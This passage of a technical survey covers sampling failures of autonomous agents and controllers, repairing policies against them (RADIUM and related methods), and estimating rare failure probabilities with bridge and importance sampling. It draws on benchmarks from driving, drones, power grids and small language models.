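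Suppose the policy in the running example has one parameter, a steady steering correction θ, so that a rollout fails when |z + θ| ≥ 4. The original policy has θ = 0. A search for the worst case returns a steady push with z = 4, and the tester trains the agent against it. Setting θ = −1 makes that run safe, with a margin of 1. It also moves the failure threshold from 4 to 5 on the positive side and from −4 to −3 on the negative side, so the failure probability rises about 21-fold, from 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.35 × 10⁻³. A second search would find a negative push, and training against it would move θ the other way.

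A chain stuck in the positive mode leads to the same mistake with thousands of samples. When the tester replays those samples with θ = −1, 99% of them are safe and the repair looks like a success. The following identity shows what the replay leaves out:

μ_new = μ_old · P(old failure still fails) + P(run was safe and now fails)

Replaying old failures measures only the first term, and only if the samples have the right frequencies. In this example the first term is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is 1.3 × 10⁻³. In RADIUM, Dawson and colleagues call the old failures "stale" and warn that a team could become overconfident after repairing all of them.

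Reinforcement learning has shown similar effects. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), simulated robots trained against a single learned adversary were sometimes slightly less robust than robots trained without one. Training against populations of three or five adversaries gave better results. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, note that earlier defences protected a policy from one adversary but left it vulnerable to new ones. They trained against a varied population instead and found that larger populations made the policy harder to exploit.

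### A distribution over repaired policies

Dawson's group treats repair as a second sampling problem. Given failing sequences x₁, …, xₙ, RADIUM defines a density over policies:

p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ p₀(θ) · exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ [J(θ, xᵢ) − J\*]₊)

As before, J is the cost of a rollout and J\* is the cost at which it counts as a failure. The prior p₀ favours policies close to the original θ₀, and the exponential favours policies that keep the cost below J\* on the sampled sequences. Dawson and Fan's 2023 method uses the plain average of J instead, so it also favours policies that lower the cost of safe runs.

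This density is closely related to ordinary retraining. If p₀ is a Gaussian with standard deviation s around θ₀, the policy with the highest density is the one that minimises

(1/n) · Σᵢ [J(θ, xᵢ) − J\*]₊ + ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2s²)

The first term is the average excess cost on the failures, and the second penalises large changes to the policy. Dawson and colleagues point out this equivalence, but argue from their experiments that sampling gives better policies than gradient descent. The penalty depends on the prior. In several of the 2023 experiments, including one on an F-16 fighter, the prior was uniform, so large changes were not penalised.

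The scale of J also matters because most failures exceed the threshold only slightly. In the running example, the average excess is 0.23. If J is |z|, a policy that prevents every sampled failure has only e^0.23, or about 1.25, times the density of one that prevents none. Multiplying J by 40 raises this ratio to about 8,000.

An exact draw from this density would be an odd way to repair a large neural network, because most of the change would be random noise. One of RADIUM's driving policies has about 64,000 parameters. Under a Gaussian prior, a typical draw differs from θ₀ by about s in every one of them, and the sampled failures constrain only a few directions. In practice, the chains are too short to produce an exact draw, and the algorithm returns the policy with the highest density in its population rather than a random one. For the power-grid designs in the 2023 paper, the noise has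 a standard deviation of 0.0014 per step, which adds up to about 0.04 over 900 steps. The repair step therefore behaves much like gradient descent with some added noise.

### Alternating between repairs and new failures

To keep the failures up to date, both methods resample them every time the policies change. RADIUM works as follows:

1. Draw n policies and n disturbance sequences from their priors.
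2. In round i of N, set the strength of both penalties to τ = 1 − e^(−αi/N).
3. Move each policy by K steps of a Markov chain whose target is the repair density for the current sequences.
4. Move each sequence by K steps of a chain whose target is the smoothed failure target, with the log-weight averaged over the new policies.
5. After N rounds, return the policy with the highest repair density and the sequences that currently attack it.

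The schedule in step 2 is the tempering described earlier, applied to both populations. It rises quickly. With α = 5 and 50 rounds, τ is 0.10 in the first round, 0.63 in the tenth and 0.92 in the 25th. In a run of five rounds it would start at 0.63, which leaves little time for chains to cross between failure modes. Dawson and Fan found that none of the problems in their 2023 paper needed tempering. The schedule printed in that paper, e^(−5i), shrinks each round although, according to the text, it should grow, so it is probably a misprint.

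The two methods use the policies differently when sampling failures. In the text of their 2023 paper, Dawson and Fan pick the policy that does best against the current failures and sample new failures for it, but their pseudocode scores each sequence by the lowest cost that any policy in the population achieves on it. Under that score, a sequence counts as dangerous only if no current policy handles it well. RADIUM averages over the policies, so it also gives weight to sequences that defeat only some of them.

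Both methods can end with quenching, the noise-free descent mentioned earlier, for instance in the last 10 of 100 rounds. Dawson and Fan report that this noticeably lowers the final cost without making the failures less diverse. However, quenched sequences lack the fluctuations of a typical failure, so a tester who wants to diagnose the repaired agent should run new chains.

Each population has only five or ten members, so a single round can easily miss a failure mode, and the method relies on later rounds to find it. The method also needs many rollouts, because each step for a policy requires a run on every failure, and each step for a failure requires a run with every policy. For the larger search problem in RADIUM, ten policies, ten failures and 50 rounds of 50 steps require about 500,000 rollouts.

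### Simulation benchmarks

The two papers cover a wide range of problem sizes:

| Task | Adjustable parameters | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 6 seekers and 10 hiders | 60 | 100 |
| Search, 12 seekers and 20 hiders | 120 | 200 |
| Formation of 5 drones | 30 | 1,280 |
| Formation of 10 drones | 100 | 1,280 |
| Power grid, 14 nodes | 32 | 20 |
| Power grid, 57 nodes | 98 | 80 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | about 1,800 | 5 |
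| Pushing an object aside | about 1,200 | 7 |
| Highway driving with a camera | 64,000 | 20 |
| Intersection driving with a camera | 64,000 | 30 |
| Drone with a camera | 84,000 | 12 |
| Grasping with a depth camera | 266,000 | 4 |

For the search, formation and grid problems, the adjustable parameters are planned paths or generator settings rather than policy weights. The F-16 and pushing tasks appear only in the 2023 paper, and the four camera tasks appear only in RADIUM.

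In 2023, Dawson and Fan compared their sampling method with domain randomisation, which minimises the average cost over random disturbances, and adversarial gradient descent, which alternates between improving a population of designs and worsening a population of disturbances. They tested each final design on 100,000 random disturbances and compared the results with the failures its method had predicted. On the formation and grid problems, the baselines' designs handled their predicted failures well, but the random tests still showed a long tail of high costs. The failures predicted by the sampling method accurately represented the worst cases.

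The repaired designs clearly beat both baselines on formation control. On the search problem, they did slightly better than adversarial descent but no better than domain randomisation. On the power grid, their best-case cost was higher because robustness costs money there, but extreme costs were much rarer.

Domain randomisation sometimes achieved a lower average cost than the sampling method. This is unsurprising, because domain randomisation minimises the average directly, while the sampling method trains the design only on failures. Dawson and Fan suggest mixing sampled failures with random disturbances during repair, but leave this to future work. The highway example in RADIUM shows why ordinary runs matter. The agent's task was to overtake two vehicles, but the repaired policy was less aggressive and avoided the risky overtaking manoeuvre. A tester should therefore check how often a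 repaired agent completes its task, as well as how often it fails.

Dawson and colleagues compared RADIUM with gradient descent on a fixed set of random disturbances, adversarial gradient descent, and Learning to Collide, which searches for failures with black-box reinforcement learning. They used four random seeds and measured failure rates on 1,000 random disturbances. On the problems without cameras, the gradient-free version of RADIUM beat Learning to Collide, and the gradient-based version beat both kinds of gradient descent. On the camera tasks, both versions had low failure rates.

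These tests reveal little about very rare failures, because 1,000 runs can't distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ from one of 10⁻⁶. At the failure rates the tests can measure, direct Monte Carlo is a practical source of training data. An agent that fails once in a thousand runs would produce about 500 failures in 500,000 rollouts. Neither paper includes a baseline that collects new failures this way in each round, so the benchmarks don't show whether Markov chains supply better training data than direct sampling.

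### The driving test on hardware

Dawson and colleagues also repaired the driving policy of a one-tenth-scale race car. The policy combined a controller that followed a planned path, a second controller that tried to avoid rear-end collisions, and a neural network that steered and accelerated using a depth camera. They trained the path and the network in simulation, repaired the policy in simulation with the gradient-based version of RADIUM, and then tested the original and repaired policies on the physical car.

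| Policy | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs | Failures in 20 hardware runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44 (4.4%) | 5 (25%) |
| Repaired | 6 (0.6%) | 1 (5%) |

The repair clearly lowered the failure rate in simulation, by a factor of seven (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 17). Dawson and colleagues also describe the repaired policy as five times safer on hardware, but the original policy failed five times there and the repaired one once, which is too few failures to show this. If the two policies were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. If the true failure rates were 25% and 5%, around 50 runs per policy would usually be enough to detect the difference.

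The hardware runs are stronger evidence of a problem with the simulator. If the original policy had failed on hardware at its simulated rate of 4.4%, the chance of five or more failures in 20 runs would have been about one in 700. The real car therefore probably fails for reasons that the simulator or its disturbance model leaves out, and a repair in simulation can't target those directly. However, Dawson and colleagues found that failures predicted in simulation also occurred on the real car.

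The other two hardware tests were demonstrations with no reported failure rates. In one, three seeker robots with an optimised search pattern found five hiders that had easily evaded the original pattern. In the other, a robot arm learned to push a bottle aside without knocking it over, although it didn't know the bottle's centre of mass.

### Which policies the alternation produces

Dawson and colleagues derive a formula for the distribution of policies that the alternation produces. To simplify the analysis, they consider one policy and one failure at a time and use an ordinary clip at zero. They treat the two steps as Gibbs sampling, which draws each variable in turn from its distribution given the others. Gibbs sampling recovers a joint distribution when every step uses a conditional of that distribution. Here, however, the failure step favours high cost and the repair step penalises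 it, and in general no joint distribution has both steps' distributions as its conditionals.

A case with two policies and two disturbance sequences shows the contradiction. The entries are J − J\*, so positive numbers are failures:

| | Sequence 1 | Sequence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | +1 | −1 |
| Policy B | −1 | +1 |

Both priors are uniform. For policy A, the failure step gives sequence 1 a weight of 1 and sequence 2 a weight of e⁻¹, so the odds of sequence 1 are e to 1. For policy B they are 1 to e. The ratio of these odds is e². In the repair step, the odds of policy A are 1 to e given sequence 1, and e to 1 given sequence 2, so the ratio is e⁻². Any joint distribution over the four pairs has a single odds ratio,

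P(A, 1) · P(B, 2) / [P(A, 2) · P(B, 1)]

and both sets of conditionals must reproduce it. Since e² and e⁻² differ, the joint distribution in the proof doesn't exist.

The conflict extends beyond this table. Dividing one conditional by the other leaves a factor of exp(J(θ, x) − J\*), so the two are compatible only if J is the sum of a term that depends on the policy and a term that depends on the disturbances. The difference in difficulty between any two sequences would then be the same for every policy, and changing the policy could never fix one kind of failure while making another worse.

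According to *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026), the alternation still converges to a unique distribution when the conditionals contradict each other, provided there are finitely many outcomes and every conditional gives each of them nonzero probability. *The Multiple Quantile Graphical Model* (2016) proves a similar result and adds that the limit depends on the order of the updates. *Discovering Inductive Bias with Gibbs Priors* (2022) describes the limit as a compromise between the conditionals and notes that characterising it is still a research problem.

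In the two-by-two example, each policy appears half the time in the long run. After a failure step, 73% of the pairs consist of a policy and the sequence that defeats it, compared with 27% after a repair step.

The formula gives the right shares of the two policies here only because the example is symmetric. An uneven example shows that it is wrong in general. Suppose policy B is safe on both sequences, with J − J\* = −1, while policy A is 3 above the threshold on sequence 1 and 1 below it on sequence 2. The alternation then spends 25% of its time at policy A, but the printed formula gives 8%. The derivation also omits the probability of a safe run from one term, and a normalising constant that depends on x. Correcting these two smaller mistakes gives 9%, still far from 25%.

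Policy A keeps recurring because the failure step sometimes draws sequence 2, on which both policies are safe. The repair step then picks A or B with equal probability. A larger population of failures would usually include sequence 1 as well, which is a practical reason to repair against many failures at once.

### Large populations and cycles

Suppose the populations are large and each step responds to the average cost over the whole opposing population, without clipping. The alternation is then a game in which one side lowers the cost and the other raises it, while the priors keep both from moving too far. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) gives the formulas for the point where two such responses balance, called a quantal response equilibrium.

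Full alternating responses don't always reach this balance. If the entries in the symmetric table are +2 and −2 and 60% of the policies start at A, the failure step puts most of its sequences where A is weak, and the repair step then moves most policies to B. The share of policies at A is 18%, 97% and 2% after the first three rounds, and it keeps swinging between extremes. With entries of +0.5 and −0.5, the swings die out and the share settles at one half.

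Moving only part of the way each time avoids this. *Entropic mean-field min-max problems via Best Response flow* (Lascu, Majka and Szpruch, 2023) proves that when both sides adjust continuously towards their best responses, they converge exponentially fast to a unique equilibrium. The proof covers games convex for one side and concave for the other, including the unclipped game here. *Non-convex entropic mean-field optimization via Best Response flow* (2025) extends the convergence result to other games, if the regularisation is strong enough. In the example with entries of ±2, replacing a quarter of each population per round is enough to stop the cycle. The short chains in RADIUM may have a similar stabilising effect, since they seldom move a population all the way to its new target. RADIUM's clipped penalties don't fit these theorems, because the two sides no longer score a run by the same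 cost.

### Retraining on failures since 2025

Parashar and Fan have continued to work on finding failures. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) cites their 2025 paper with Zhang and Li, *Cost-aware discovery of contextual failures using Bayesian active learning*. Other groups have developed ways to repair the policy, mostly using generative models instead of Markov chains.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, generate dangerous traffic with a diffusion model and fine-tune the driving policy on it. In every round, they regenerate the traffic for the current policy, and they gradually make the attacks more aggressive. On the scenes used for tuning, the failure rate of a rule-based driving policy fell by 100% under mild attacks and by 43% under stronger ones. On new scenes, it fell by between 30% and 37.5%. Much of the gain under mild attacks was therefore overfitting to the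 tuning scenes.

Several other methods update their set of failures as the policy changes. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) attacks the latest version of a driving policy to avoid overfitting to a fixed set of scenarios. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) collects new failures from a language-model agent in each round. The current agent attempts a set of tasks, proposes corrections for its own failures, and trains on the corrections that pass a verifier.

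An agent trained only on new failures can forget earlier repairs, as in the uneven example above. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) keeps the training data from all previous rounds so that robots retain what they have learned, and creates more examples by perturbing observed failures in simulation. *SPHINX* (2026) adds its generated driving scenarios to the policy's original training data, a mixture close to the one Dawson and Fan suggested. *Fail2Progress* (2025) starts from a failure on a real robot and creates 20 varied simulated scenes for fine-tuning. It does this with Stein variational inference, which moves a set of samples towards a target distribution while keeping them apart.

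In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) instead keep at most five dangerous variants of each traffic scene, discarding the oldest when a new one arrives. Every 25,000 training steps, a neural network predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each stored scenario, and training then favours scenarios where the policy will probably fail. The full system needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than baseline methods.

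Mei and colleagues also address failures that no policy could avoid. Training on these teaches the agent little about which action is better and can make it drive too cautiously. They had a rule-based expert drive through the generated scenarios and fine-tuned the generator toward those the expert could survive. The number of unsolvable scenarios fell from 606 to 20 out of about 15,000, while the average time to collision stayed near 0.58 seconds, so the remaining scenarios were about as dangerous as before.

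The same filter would be useful with Markov chain samples. In RADIUM's repair density, an unavoidable collision has no effect if its cost is the same under every policy. But if the cost rises with impact speed, the density is higher for policies that drive slowly everywhere, even though the collision still happens. A tester can remove sequences with unavoidable collisions before the repair step, as long as the final estimate of the failure probability still includes them.

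## From sampled failures to an unbiased failure probability

To decide whether an agent is safe enough to use, a team needs both a collection of failures and the failure probability μ. A Markov chain supplies only the failures, because μ cancels in its acceptance rule. The team can compute the density p(x) at every sampled failure, but μ is the integral of p(x) over the failure region, so it also depends on the region's volume, which the chain doesn't measure. To get μ, the team has to compare the failure distribution with another distribution whose normalising constant they already know.

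### A reference density inside the failure region

In *Markov chain Monte Carlo for computing rare-event probabilities*, Gudmundsson and Hult (2012) make the comparison with a density v(x) of the tester's choosing. It must be zero on every safe sequence and integrate to one over the set F of failing ones. The tester then averages v(x)/p(x) over the chain's samples. Under the failure distribution, which is p(x)/μ on F, the expected value is

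∫_F [v(x)/p(x)] · [p(x)/μ] dx = (1/μ) · ∫_F v(x) dx = 1/μ

The average is therefore an unbiased estimate of 1/μ once the chain has reached its target, and it needs no further rollouts. With n independent samples, its relative variance (the variance divided by the square of the true value) is

(1/n) · (μ · ∫_F v(x)²/p(x) dx − 1)

This is zero when v is the failure distribution itself, so a good v resembles it.

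The simplest choice of v is the nominal distribution restricted to a set B of failing sequences whose nominal probability P(B) the tester can calculate. The estimate of μ is then P(B) divided by the share of the chain's samples that lie in B. Gudmundsson and Hult use this to estimate the probability that a sum of heavy-tailed random steps exceeds a high threshold. When such a sum is large, the cause is usually one very large step, so they let B be the event that a single step exceeds the threshold on its own, whose probability has a simple formula. They prove that the relative variance of each sample tends to zero as the sum becomes less likely to exceed the threshold.

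In the running example, v could spread z evenly over the intervals from 4 to 4.5 and from −4.5 to −4, and leave the fluctuations unchanged. The relative variance is then 0.61/n, and 61 independent samples give a standard error of 10%. But this choice relies on knowing exactly where the failures are. With a real agent, part of v will usually lie on safe sequences. If only 30% of it lies on failing ones, the estimate of μ is more than three times too high. If v is the nominal distribution, v(x)/p(x) is 1 for every sample and the average contains no information about μ. The tester could run sequences drawn from v to measure what fraction fail, but those rollouts would already be enough for an importance sampling estimate.

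A smoothed target also gives positive density to safe sequences, so v can be the whole nominal distribution. This choice leads to the average of 1/w that Chakraborty and colleagues found unstable. In the running example with k = 10, the resulting estimate of μ would typically be about a hundred times too high, even with 10,000 independent samples. Most of the true average comes from ordinary runs with |z| below 2, which the chain almost never visits.

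Gudmundsson and Hult point out that inverting the average also biases the estimate of μ and can make its variance infinite. If no sample falls where v is positive, the average is zero and its inverse is infinite, so they cap the estimate at one.

A chain stuck in one failure mode can also distort the result. The average then tends to the share of v in that mode divided by the mode's probability. If v and the chain both cover only the positive mode, the estimate is half the true μ. If v covers both modes equally, the estimate is correct here only because the modes are equally likely. In the altered example, which fails at z ≥ 4 or z ≤ −4.5, the same v and a chain stuck in the positive mode would give 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the true value of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵.

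### A ladder from the nominal distribution to the failures

The nominal distribution has a normalising constant of exactly one, so a tester can start there and measure how the constant changes on the way to the failures. Take a series of smoothed targets p(x)·exp(−k_j[m(x)]₊) with increasing steepness k_j, starting at k₀ = 0, and let Z_j be the normalising constant of target j. With J the last level,

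μ = (Z₁/Z₀) · (Z₂/Z₁) · … · (Z_J/Z_{J−1}) · (failure share at level J)

Each ratio compares two similar distributions, so it is much easier to estimate than μ. Let Δ be the increase in steepness from level j − 1 to level j. The average of exp(−Δ[m]₊) over samples from level j − 1 estimates Z_j/Z_{j−1}. Bridge sampling uses samples from both levels:

Z_j/Z_{j−1} = (average of exp(−Δ[m]₊/2) at level j − 1) / (average of exp(+Δ[m]₊/2) at level j)

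This works because, with ρ denoting the unnormalised densities, the upper average has expected value ∫√(ρ_{j−1}ρ_j) dx / Z_{j−1} and the lower one has the same integral divided by Z_j. The integral cancels in the ratio of these expected values, leaving Z_j / Z_{j−1}.

Neural bridge sampling, the method of Sinha and colleagues, builds the ladder as it goes:

1. Draw N sequences from p(x) and run them.
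2. Choose the largest increase in steepness for which the estimated ratio is at least α and the predicted failure share is at most s.
3. Resample the sequences by their weights, as in sequential Monte Carlo, and move each with T steps of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.
4. Train a normalizing flow that maps the new population to unit Gaussians.
5. Estimate the ratio with the bridge formula, after the flows have mapped both levels to similar Gaussians so that they overlap more.
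6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until a share s of the sequences fails.

This takes N(1 + JT) rollouts with gradients, and another 2JN to evaluate the warped densities. In the running example with α = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the ladder has four levels. A thousand sequences with ten steps per level would take 49,000 rollouts in total.

Sinha and colleagues tested six systems. The first is a two-dimensional toy problem. The second is MountainCar, in which a neural network drives a car up a hill. An earlier project had formally verified this controller for cars that start at rest, and the test adds a tiny random starting velocity. The next two are rocket designs that must land within 15 metres of a pad's centre, with 100 random inputs describing wind gusts. The last two are agents that drive a simulated racing car from camera images on randomly generated tracks. The racing simulator provides no gradients, so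 the team took them from a Gaussian process surrogate.

On each task, every method had the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 rollouts. The table gives the root-mean-square relative error over ten trials. Adaptive multilevel splitting is closely related to subset simulation.

| System | μ | Direct | Multilevel splitting | Bridge without flows | Neural bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
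| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

For the first rocket, direct Monte Carlo would need about 4 million rollouts to reach the same 10% error. The flows made little difference there but mattered on MountainCar, where the failure region is so irregular in shape that splitting and the plain bridge did worse than direct sampling. The racing figures leave out any constant bias, because the reference values come from only 2 million rollouts, or about 50 and 19 failures. The comparison also counts a rollout with its gradient as one rollout, which favours the bridge methods when gradients are slow to compute.

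The estimates were accurate enough to inform design decisions. Only neural bridge sampling could establish with confidence that the first rocket's failure probability exceeded the team's limit of 10⁻⁵. One of the two racing agents was more than twice as likely as the other to fail badly, even though their average scores were almost identical (903 and 899).

Sinha and colleagues prove that, in the limit of many sequences and perfectly mixed chains, the number of levels grows with log(1/μ) and the mean-square relative error is at most 2JD/N, where D measures how poorly neighbouring levels overlap. The tester can estimate the error from a single run, but if that run has lost a failure mode, the error estimate leaves it out too.

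With a ladder fixed in advance and the simple forward averages, the product would be exactly unbiased for any N, even if the chains mixed badly. To reduce the variance, neural bridge sampling adapts the ladder and divides one average by another, so its estimate is no longer exactly unbiased. Even an exactly unbiased estimate can be far off in a single run. In Kanjilal and Bect's test of subset simulation, the average over many runs was almost correct, but most single runs gave estimates that were far too low.

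### Importance sampling from a fitted proposal

A third approach uses the chain only to find out where the failures are. The tester fits a proposal distribution q(x) to the sampled failures, draws N fresh sequences from it, runs them all, and computes

μ̂ = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1{m(xᵢ) ≤ 0} · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The weight p(x)/q(x) corrects for drawing some sequences more often than they occur in operation. Each term has the expected value

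∫ q(x) · 1{m(x) ≤ 0} · p(x)/q(x) dx = ∫_F p(x) dx = μ

so the estimate is unbiased for every N. The proof requires q(x) to be positive on every failing sequence that has positive nominal density, because the first integral omits any sequence that q can't produce. The tester must also be able to compute p(x)/q(x) exactly, including both normalising constants, and must choose N in advance and count every safe rollout as a zero.

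The proposal q must be final before the fresh rollouts begin, but it can depend on the chain's samples in any way, since the calculation holds for each possible q. The chain therefore doesn't need to have mixed, because a poor chain leads to a poor q, which increases the variance without introducing bias. Reusing the chain's samples in the formula would break the proof, because they don't come from q.

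Testers sometimes divide by the sum of all the weights instead of by N, which is useful when they know p only up to a constant. The resulting estimate is biased. In the running example, an estimate from 450 rollouts of a good proposal would typically be several times too high, because few of those rollouts resemble the ordinary safe runs that account for most of the nominal probability.

The relative variance of the unbiased estimate is

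(1/N) · (∫_F p(x)²/q(x) dx / μ² − 1)

If q were the failure distribution, every weight would equal μ and the variance would be zero. The tester can't use that q because computing its density requires μ, but the chain has already sampled from it. The tester can fit q to those samples by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that maximise the average of log q(x). With enough samples, this minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the failure distribution to q, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For a Gaussian proposal, the exact solution is the mean and covariance of the samples, as *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020) notes.

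The cross-entropy method minimises the same divergence without a Markov chain. It draws rollouts from the current proposal, weights them, refits the proposal, and moves the threshold towards failure in stages. Chan and Kroese's *Improved cross-entropy method for estimation* (2012) addresses its weakness in high dimensions, where a few rollouts can carry nearly all the weight. The improved version samples the zero-variance distribution with a Markov chain and fits the proposal to those samples in a single step. *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* (2022), which uses the improved method for economic models, cites later work by Chan and Eisenstat as showing that the single step is more accurate.

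In the running example, suppose q is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, one for each mode. Each Gaussian shifts the mean of every gust by its mode's average push, 0.42 or −0.42, and keeps the nominal variance. About 59% of rollouts drawn from q fail, and a relative standard error of 10% takes about 450 rollouts, compared with 1.6 million for direct Monte Carlo.

The figure of 450 rollouts holds only if the tester knows the average push exactly. If the tester estimates a mean for each of the 100 gusts from 50 independent failures per mode, the added error raises the figure to about 4,000. A Crank–Nicolson chain that yields one independent failure every 60 rollouts would need another 6,000 to produce those failures, for a total of about 10,000, not counting the search for the two modes. With 400 failures per mode, the second stage takes only about 600 rollouts, but the chains take 48,000.

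The covariance is riskier to fit than the mean. The tester needs about 2,400 rollouts instead of 450 if the proposal makes the fluctuations in the 99 irrelevant directions 10% too large, and about 9,000 if it makes them 10% too small. Maximum likelihood also fits a very narrow Gaussian in the direction of the push, because sampled failures have nearly the same total push, and this makes the variance of the weights infinite. In this example a typical estimate would be only about 2% too low, but keeping the nominal variance avoids the problem.

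A full covariance matrix for 100 gusts has 5,050 separate entries. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) reduces this number by fitting the covariance of each mixture component in only a few directions. The paper tests the approach on an aircraft ground-collision avoidance system.

### Proposals that miss a failure mode

Suppose the chain never left the positive mode, so the proposal is a single Gaussian with an average push of +0.42. The estimate is still unbiased because this proposal has positive density everywhere. But it produces a negative failure only about once in 10¹⁶ rollouts, with a weight of around 3 × 10¹¹. These rare failures account for half of the estimate's expected value. In practice the tester will never see one, so the estimate will be close to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, half the true μ. After 450 rollouts the standard error computed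 from the weights will be about 10%, the same as with the good proposal, and more rollouts will shrink it without correcting the estimate.

Fitting one Gaussian to both modes avoids the omission but wastes rollouts. The fitted push has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4.2 in z, so about two-thirds of the rollouts land in the safe gap between the modes. Reaching a 10% standard error takes about 1,750 rollouts. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) shows the same problem and addresses it by fitting the proposal in the coordinates of a normalizing flow, which places samples closer to the two failure regions.

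A defensive mixture protects against extreme weights by drawing a fraction λ of the rollouts from the nominal distribution:

q_λ(x) = (1 − λ) · q(x) + λ · p(x)

Since q_λ(x) is at least λ·p(x), no weight can exceed 1/λ. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this method, which it traces to Hesterberg (1995), to estimate very low error rates of language models. Bounding the weights this way requires few extra rollouts when q is good. With λ = 0.1, the two-mode proposal in the running example needs about 510 instead of 450.

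The mixture limits the damage from a missing mode but doesn't find the mode quickly. With the one-mode proposal and λ = 0.1, a sample of 5,000 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing a negative failure. If one appears, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 30 times the true μ. Otherwise the estimate stays near half of μ. A reliable 10% standard error would take about 8 million rollouts, five times as many as direct Monte Carlo. In general, a defensive mixture guarantees only that N rollouts will be about as informative as λN direct ones.

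A better defensive component covers failures that the chain could plausibly have missed. In the running example, the tester could replace the nominal 10% with the broad Gaussian, which applies the same steady push with a random size and sign. Even a tester who knows only the positive mode could choose this component. About one rollout in 60 would then be a negative failure, and reaching the 10% standard error would take about 9,000 rollouts. For a real agent, such a component might reverse the sign of every sensor error or add a constant bias to each sensor in turn.

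Standard errors based on the observed weights can be misleading in small samples even when no mode is missing. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance sampling estimate whose accuracy is guaranteed, at a given confidence level, for a finite number of samples.

### A proposal that depends on the simulator's state

A fixed Gaussian for each time step can't respond to what happens during the run. A push to the left makes a pendulum more likely to fall if it is already leaning left, but less likely if it is leaning right. *Automated state-dependent importance sampling for Markov jump processes* fitted proposals that depend on the current state to samples from the zero-variance distribution, for queues and chemical reactions. Delecki and colleagues' 2024 method, SPAIS (State-dependent Proposal Adaptive Importance Sampling), does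 the same for autonomous agents, using the neural network described earlier.

The weight of a rollout is a product over its time steps, where s_t is the simulator's state:

p(x)/q(x) = Π_t p(x_t | s_t) / q(x_t | s_t)

The probabilities of everything else in the simulator are the same in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. In each iteration, the algorithm uses a new batch of rollouts to update its stored runs by independence Metropolis and refit the network. It also keeps every rollout, including those the chain rejects, in a pool with its weight. The final estimate is the average over the pool.

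The pooled estimate is unbiased even though the proposal keeps changing. Each batch is drawn from a network that depends only on earlier batches, so every term has expected value μ given everything that came before. The logistic target and the chain's errors affect only how good a proposal the network becomes.

Equal weighting has a drawback, because early batches come from a network that is still close to the nominal distribution. Suppose this phase takes up 5,000 of 50,000 rollouts and μ is 2 × 10⁻⁵. In nine trials out of ten, these rollouts contain no failure, which lowers the estimate by about 10%. Otherwise they usually contain one, with a weight near 1, which adds about 2 × 10⁻⁵ and roughly doubles the estimate. The tester can discard early batches without introducing bias if they fix the number in advance.

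Delecki and colleagues tested SPAIS on four systems: a pendulum with 20 torque disturbances, a car at a crosswalk, an aircraft collision avoidance system facing an unpredictable intruder, and the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system. They compared it with direct Monte Carlo, the cross-entropy method, and PG-AIS, which learns a proposal by reinforcement learning. They ran each method for ten trials of 50,000 rollouts. The first percentage in each cell is the average signed error, and the second is the average absolute error.

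| Method | Pendulum, μ = 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | Crosswalk, μ = 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | Aircraft, μ = 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | F-16, μ = 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo | −39%, 81% | +15%, 28% | +30%, 54% | +39%, 74% |
| Cross-entropy | −54%, 53% | −22%, 22% | −18%, 26% | +63%, 113% |
| PG-AIS | −41%, 47% | −26%, 41% | −91%, 91% | −91%, 94% |
| SPAIS | −4%, 6% | −2%, 9% | −5%, 18% | +6%, 9% |

SPAIS had the smallest errors on every system. The reference values come from 10 million direct rollouts, which found only about 200 pendulum failures, so the pendulum reference has a standard error of about 7%. SPAIS's true error on the pendulum could therefore be somewhat larger or smaller than 4%. Direct Monte Carlo is exactly unbiased, but its average errors still reached 39%, so ten trials reveal little about bias when each contains only a few failures.

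In the pendulum experiment, the cross-entropy method missed a mode, as in the running example. It missed falls in one direction, and its estimates came out 54% low with a spread of only 5 percentage points, so a tester who repeated the method would have seen excellent agreement between runs. Delecki and colleagues call the error a bias, but the formula is still unbiased because a Gaussian proposal can in principle produce falls in both directions. The missing half of the probability comes from samples with large weights that are too rare to appear in ten trials.

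### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applied the same ideas to small language models with one, two or four layers. The random input is a short text whose words or word fragments (tokens) are drawn independently from a specified distribution, such as English words or fragments of Python code. A "failure" occurs when the model ranks one particular token as the most likely continuation. The chosen tokens had failure probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured with 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method then had about 65,000 model calls to estimate them.

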